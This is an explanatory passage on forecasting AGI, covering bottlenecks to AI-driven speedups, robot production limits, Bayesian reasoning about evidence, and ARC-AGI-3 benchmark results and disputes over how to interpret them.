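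### Why the slowest step matters

A system that can do most of a job may speed up the whole job much less than people expect. If AI does a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process runs faster by a factor of:

1 / (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*)

If AI makes 70% of the work 100 times faster, the whole project runs 1/(0.3 + 0.007), or about 3.3, times faster. A 100-day project would still take almost 31 days, because the work that AI doesn't speed up takes 30. Making the AI infinitely fast would save less than one more day. For the whole project to run ten times faster, AI would have to make about 91% of the work 100 times faster.

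In AI research, the slow part is often waiting for computers to finish an experiment. If programming and analysis took 70% of a project and training runs took 30%, very fast AI researchers would speed it up about 3.3 times. If they also halved the time spent on training runs by choosing their experiments well, the speedup would be 6.4 times. This work doesn't require a robot, so a purely cognitive AGI could speed up AI research a great deal before it reached the limits of the available chips. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some experts expect AI-driven research to cause an explosion in AI capabilities.

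Laboratory science depends more on physical work. The Gradient describes a research process with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI speeds up only the first, people still have to do the pipetting before they can write the next paper. Pipetting is much easier for a robot than housework, because a laboratory can use identical tubes in fixed positions. But using robots doesn't make a cell culture grow faster or shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

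The same essay applies the idea to the whole economy, using the economist William Baumol's work on uneven growth. In a simple example, an economy needs equal amounts of writing and building, and half of its workers do each. If AI makes writing 100 times faster, nearly all the writers can move to building. The number of builders then almost doubles, and so total output also almost doubles, far less than the hundredfold gain in writing speed.

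The essay points to housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which make up more than a third of the American economy. If that third didn't improve at all and nothing could replace it, endless progress elsewhere would only triple total output. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, because much of the work in those industries is planning and paperwork. The essay also counted driving among the things AI had failed to do, but robotaxis now carry paying passengers. Even tripling output would be a dramatic change. Over 20 years, it would mean growth of about 5.6% a year, while long-run growth per person in the leading economies has never exceeded 3%.

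### Would AGI in software soon solve robotics?

Many copies of a cognitive AGI could do robotics research at once, working on better simulators, hand designs and training methods and studying every failed attempt. Better software would also improve existing robots without hardware changes. Once one robot had learned to load a dishwasher, its makers could copy the skill to every robot of the same model. GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots better than policies built for the purpose, which gives some support to the view that physical ability would soon follow cognitive AGI. If so, including manual work in the definition would make little difference to the date of AGI.

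One reply is that robots have to practise in the real world, where trials are slow. This matters less when there are more robots. At six minutes a trial, one robot would need more than 11 years to complete a million trials, but 1,000 robots could finish them in just over four days. Durability tests are harder to shorten. To find out whether a robot's fingers last for a year of normal use, engineers have to wait a year or rely on an accelerated test that may miss some kinds of wear.

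A stronger reply is that someone has to build the robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly can do most manual work. They estimate that makers produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision gears that let small motors move heavy limbs. The world makes about 3 million gears of one such type a year, and a humanoid needs six of them, which limits production to 500,000 humanoids a year even if no other industry buys these gears.

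Both limits would ease as companies invested. Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand, such as that for American fighter planes in the Second World War, when yearly growth in production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. If a surge in demand for robots began at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly be producing 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If each robot worked day and night and replaced four people, ten million robots would do the work of 40 million people, whereas billions of people do physical work today.

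These estimates assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that help build more robots. Supporters of the software-first view could fairly object that AGI would change both. Denain and Rivière agree that robots building robots would speed up the expansion, but only after the first few waves of production, because it would take many capable robots to make much difference.

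The two sides may therefore be forecasting different things. A robot that can do nearly any manual job could appear within a few years of a cognitive AGI, perhaps sooner. That robot would satisfy a definition based on ability, such as the Metaculus question's. But employers could not replace most manual workers until factories had built enough robots, which would take years longer.

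## When is a result in one domain evidence about AGI?

A result is evidence that AGI is near if it is more likely to appear when AGI is near than when it isn't. Even an impressive result should barely change anyone's forecast if a specialised program could have produced it just as easily.

### The likelihood test

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and a company then announces a new result. You judge that the result had a 90% chance of appearing by now if AGI is that close, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Out of 100 possible worlds, AGI is close in 20, and 18 of those contain the result. AGI isn't close in the other 80, but 48 of those contain the result too. You now know that you live in one of the 66 worlds with the result, so the chance that AGI is close is 18 in 66, or 27%:

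(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

How far a result should move the estimate depends only on the ratio of the two chances, which here is 1.5. A much rarer result, with chances of 9% and 6%, would also raise the estimate to 27%. Chances of 90% and 10%, a ratio of 9, would raise it to 69%.

You can also apply the test to a result that doesn't appear. In the same example, the chance of not seeing the result is 10% if AGI is close and 40% if it isn't, so its absence would cut the estimate from 20% to 6%. Passing a test that nearly any advanced AI would pass is therefore weak evidence, much weaker than failing it.

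People who disagree about AGI will often disagree about these chances too, and nobody can measure them. It helps to write them down before the result is known. It is also easy to count the same evidence several times. If you treated the three famous proofs of 2026 as separate results, each with a ratio of 1.5, your estimate would rise from 20% to 46%. But if one advance in training on checkable problems produced all three, the second and third add little, and the estimate should stay closer to 27%.

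### What weakens a result

Training a system for a particular test makes it more likely to pass, even if AGI is far away. The ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, were meant to prevent this. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), by the nonprofit that runs the tests, explains how a developer could still train for them. A model can write new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the solutions, until it has practised on millions of puzzles much like the hidden test puzzles.

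The foundation suspects that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the puzzles contained only numbers, and the instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites similar evidence from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Given a written description of a bug, models correctly named the file containing it far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects.

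A high score is also weaker evidence about AGI when people have helped the system, because it partly measures their ingenuity. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one ARC-AGI-3 game by itself and 97.1% with software that researchers at Duke University had built around it. On another game it scored 0% both with and without the software. The researchers had designed the software while looking at three other games, so its strategies suited some new games and not others.

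Selective reporting also makes a result weaker evidence about AGI. Suppose a company has ten unrelated tests, and its model has a 30% chance of a record score on each if AGI is close and a 10% chance if it isn't. Someone who gives a 20% chance that AGI is close should raise that estimate to 43% after a record on a test the company named in advance. If the company instead runs all ten tests and announces only the best result, it will have at least one record to announce 97% of the time if AGI is close and 65% of the time if it isn't, so the announcement should raise the estimate only to 27%.

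Test designers introduce the opposite bias when they choose tasks because machines fail at them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an important characteristic of ARC-AGI tasks is that they stay hard for AI and easy for people. Models will therefore do badly when such a test comes out, whether AGI is three years away or thirty. Burnell and colleagues recommend using tasks of varied difficulty and format, keeping them private, and having an independent party check the results.

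### Gato, "Sparks", Tesla and the proofs

In May 2022 DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, one of its developers, declared that "the game is over" and that all that remained was to make such systems bigger and better. But Gato could do so many things because DeepMind had trained it on 604 tasks, mostly by having it copy demonstrations. It needed further training to learn tasks left out of its original training, and for one of them, a boxing game, the original training didn't help. A network like this could exist just as easily if AGI were decades away.

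In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Microsoft researchers tested an early version of GPT-4 on mathematics, programming, medicine, law and psychology, and concluded that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete form of AGI. They also made unusual requests, such as for code that draws a unicorn, because the model was unlikely to have memorised the answers. But they didn't know what was in its training data, they chose the examples themselves, and they described their approach as subjective and informal. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI. GPT-4's range is stronger evidence than Gato's, but the model scored only 27 out of 100 when Hendrycks and colleagues later measured it against their definition of AGI.

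Elon Musk has argued that cars can't fully drive themselves until someone solves "real-world AI", and suggested in 2022 that Tesla might play a role in AGI because its AI trains on the outside world. If driving required general intelligence, a driverless taxi would be excellent evidence that AGI was near. But Waymo's system only drives, so its service shows that driving doesn't require general intelligence, at least in mapped cities with remote staff. A car that could handle any road and any emergency without help would be stronger evidence, since no specialised system has managed that.

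The proofs of 2026 are harder to judge. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models can automate any field where they have enough knowledge and a program can give them exact feedback. Mathematics has both, so one might expect such proofs even if AGI were far away. People also chose the problems and, for the Riemann hypothesis, outlined the argument. But few people who expected AGI to take decades predicted these proofs, and those who thought them unlikely in 2022 can't now say they expected them. A general-purpose model also disproved the unit distance conjecture, so that result is better evidence than a chess program's victory would be.

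### The claim that AGI had arrived by February 2026

Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the group includes philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, and concludes that people are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence."

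The commentary relies on an accumulation of evidence rather than one decisive test. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California describes three levels of evidence. The lowest requires basic literacy and good conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance at an olympiad, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. The commentary says that leading language models have reached the first two levels, and that we accept similar evidence of intelligence in people.

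Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, calls the commentary excellent, though the title qualifies the claim that AGI is here with the word "jagged". Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that benchmarks measure specific abilities under controlled conditions, so success on them doesn't entail general intelligence.

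The two sides disagree mainly about whether an exam result means the same thing for a machine as for a person. Someone who passes a medical exam can almost certainly also count the chairs in a room and learn a simple game, because these abilities normally go together in people, but they needn't in a model. The same result is therefore much stronger evidence of general ability in a person than in a model, and treating the two alike overstates the evidence from the model's result. Chen and colleagues could reply that their case rests on many abilities and that people are uneven too. But a month after the commentary appeared, a new test showed that leading models couldn't learn games that ordinary people could pick up in minutes.

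### The ARC-AGI-3 results

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026. Each environment is a small video game on a 64-by-64 grid, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to work out what each action does and how to win, then complete a series of levels. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols.

The score depends on how many actions the system needs to complete each level. If a good human player needs *h* actions and the system needs *a*, the system scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap just above human efficiency. Taking twice as many actions as the human earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels, a system that matched people on the first two and then got stuck would score 20%.

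People solved every game, while the best leading model scored 0.5%. But ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

OpenAI also objected to how the foundation ran its models. After every action, the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning and kept only the notes in its reply. It dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

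The foundation now reports results for its standard setup and for an adapted one that lets each company's model manage its memory as intended. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Released or tested | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
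| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

An earlier report had put Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard setup, and it leads on either figure.

After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different setups, and that TNW had also made the mistake of comparing them. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a huge improvement in two months.

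But TNW's headline goes too far. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory settings, even though it played the easier public games, so most of GPT-6 Astra's success must have come from the model. The adapted setup also gives no hints about the games. Burnell and colleagues warn that judging a model together with its software can be like deciding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. The comparison doesn't fit well here, because the human testers could also remember their reasoning between moves.

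Other entries had much more help. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built around an open model, that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the foundation's contest. The system tested hypotheses about each game's rules in short bursts of actions and recorded what it learned in files. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices together, so the score is weak evidence about the underlying model's general ability.

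### What did success show?

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. In March it said that beating ARC-AGI-3 would mean matching people's efficiency on games the system had never seen. GPT-6 Astra met that standard on the adapted setup, using fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize admits that it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

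The foundation still says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and recalls saying at the launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI. Its two main reasons for caution are that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life, and that it believes a future AGI should also succeed on the standard setup. Efficiency also depends on what you measure. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra cost about $475 a game, while the foundation paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

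OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in the Australian magazine Information Age, replied that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence and that no single test will ever be enough.

The likelihood test supports the foundation's caution. Any AGI should be able to learn these games, so the March scores were strong evidence that AGI had not arrived. Success removes that objection, but a system that learns simple games well could still lack other abilities. It is also unclear how much the companies practised on similar games. The foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes memorisation less likely, but a company could have generated thousands of its own games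 to practise on.

### What do failures show?

Many people use failures to argue that AGI is far away. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the model's 7.8% score "scandalous", given that OpenAI's models could refute a conjecture by Erdős. That was a fair description, but the gap nearly closed within two months.

A failure is much better evidence about whether AGI already exists than about whether it will arrive soon. If you give a 20% chance that AGI already exists, the errors today's models make in reading clocks should cut your estimate to about 1%, assuming an AGI would have perhaps a 5% chance of misreading clocks that often, compared with 95% for other systems. If you instead give a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, the errors are weaker evidence. Today's models might well misread clocks even if AGI is that close, with perhaps an 80% chance, compared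 with 95% if it is further off. The errors should then lower your estimate only to about 17%.

The definition of AGI also matters, because failing at household chores counts against a system only if AGI has to include physical work. Walsh strongly doubts that GPT-6 Astra can easily do everything an eight-year-old can. If he is right, the model doesn't meet a definition that requires matching people at everything, but it might still meet one that requires only doing most paid office work.

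Evidence of failure can also become outdated, or be misdescribed from the start. Margondai and colleagues present ARC-AGI-2 as one of the more durable human advantages because leading systems scored under 5% in 2025. By November 2026, the best systems scored more than 90%. They also say that robots succeed at 12% of "real household tasks", but that figure came from a simulation.

### The first-step fallacy

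The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s until his death in 2017, thought researchers kept mistaking early successes for steps along a continuous path to human intelligence, on which any improvement counted as progress. He called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

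The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell lists this as the first of four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The second is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. The third is to give programs and tests names that overstate what they do or measure, such as calling a test "reading comprehension" when a system can pass it by matching words. A test with "AGI" in its name has the same problem. The fourth is to assume that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body.

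Dreyfus's objection shows that progress on a task isn't necessarily progress towards AGI, but it can't show which steps don't lead there. A model that predicted the next word once seemed unlikely to lead to AGI, but its successors now prove theorems. One test is whether a system improves at tasks nobody prepared it for. GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots better than policies built for the purpose, which may be better evidence of generality than proving another theorem. That evidence would be much weaker if OpenAI had trained the model to control robots.

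### Who is moving the standard?

AI's supporters often complain that sceptics change their definition of intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Forrester's criticism of Marcus is one example. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that people who always predict failure just beyond the latest success are dogmatic.

Sceptics can reply that changing a standard is sometimes right. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but could do nothing except play chess. Chess had turned out to be a bad test of general intelligence, so it made sense to stop using it. This defence works only if the sceptic explains why the old test failed and says what result would now change their mind, since otherwise their view doesn't depend on evidence.

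Marcus has named requirements for AGI, and his reaction to GPT-6 Astra was partly positive. In the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him saying that reports suggested a "genuine advance". He also felt vindicated because the model wrote down explicit symbols and rules for each game, an approach he has long recommended. But the result may count against him if the model learned to do this through ordinary training, without engineers adding a separate system for handling symbols. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to show whether it did.

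Companies also change the standard for AGI. Jensen Huang announced AGI without defining it. Sam Altman, whose company's charter is about building AGI, recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

The foundation behind the ARC tests openly describes the gap between AI and people as a moving target and replaces each test as models master it. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet calling this a surprising and important leap, though OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public examples. Chollet also said at the time that AGI would have arrived once nobody could think of tasks that were easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, which gives the series a possible end that most moving standards lack.

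Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, the next version, is planned for early 2027 and will test whether AI can invent new ideas. If most people also find its tasks hard, a low score would no longer show that AI lacks an ability ordinary people have.
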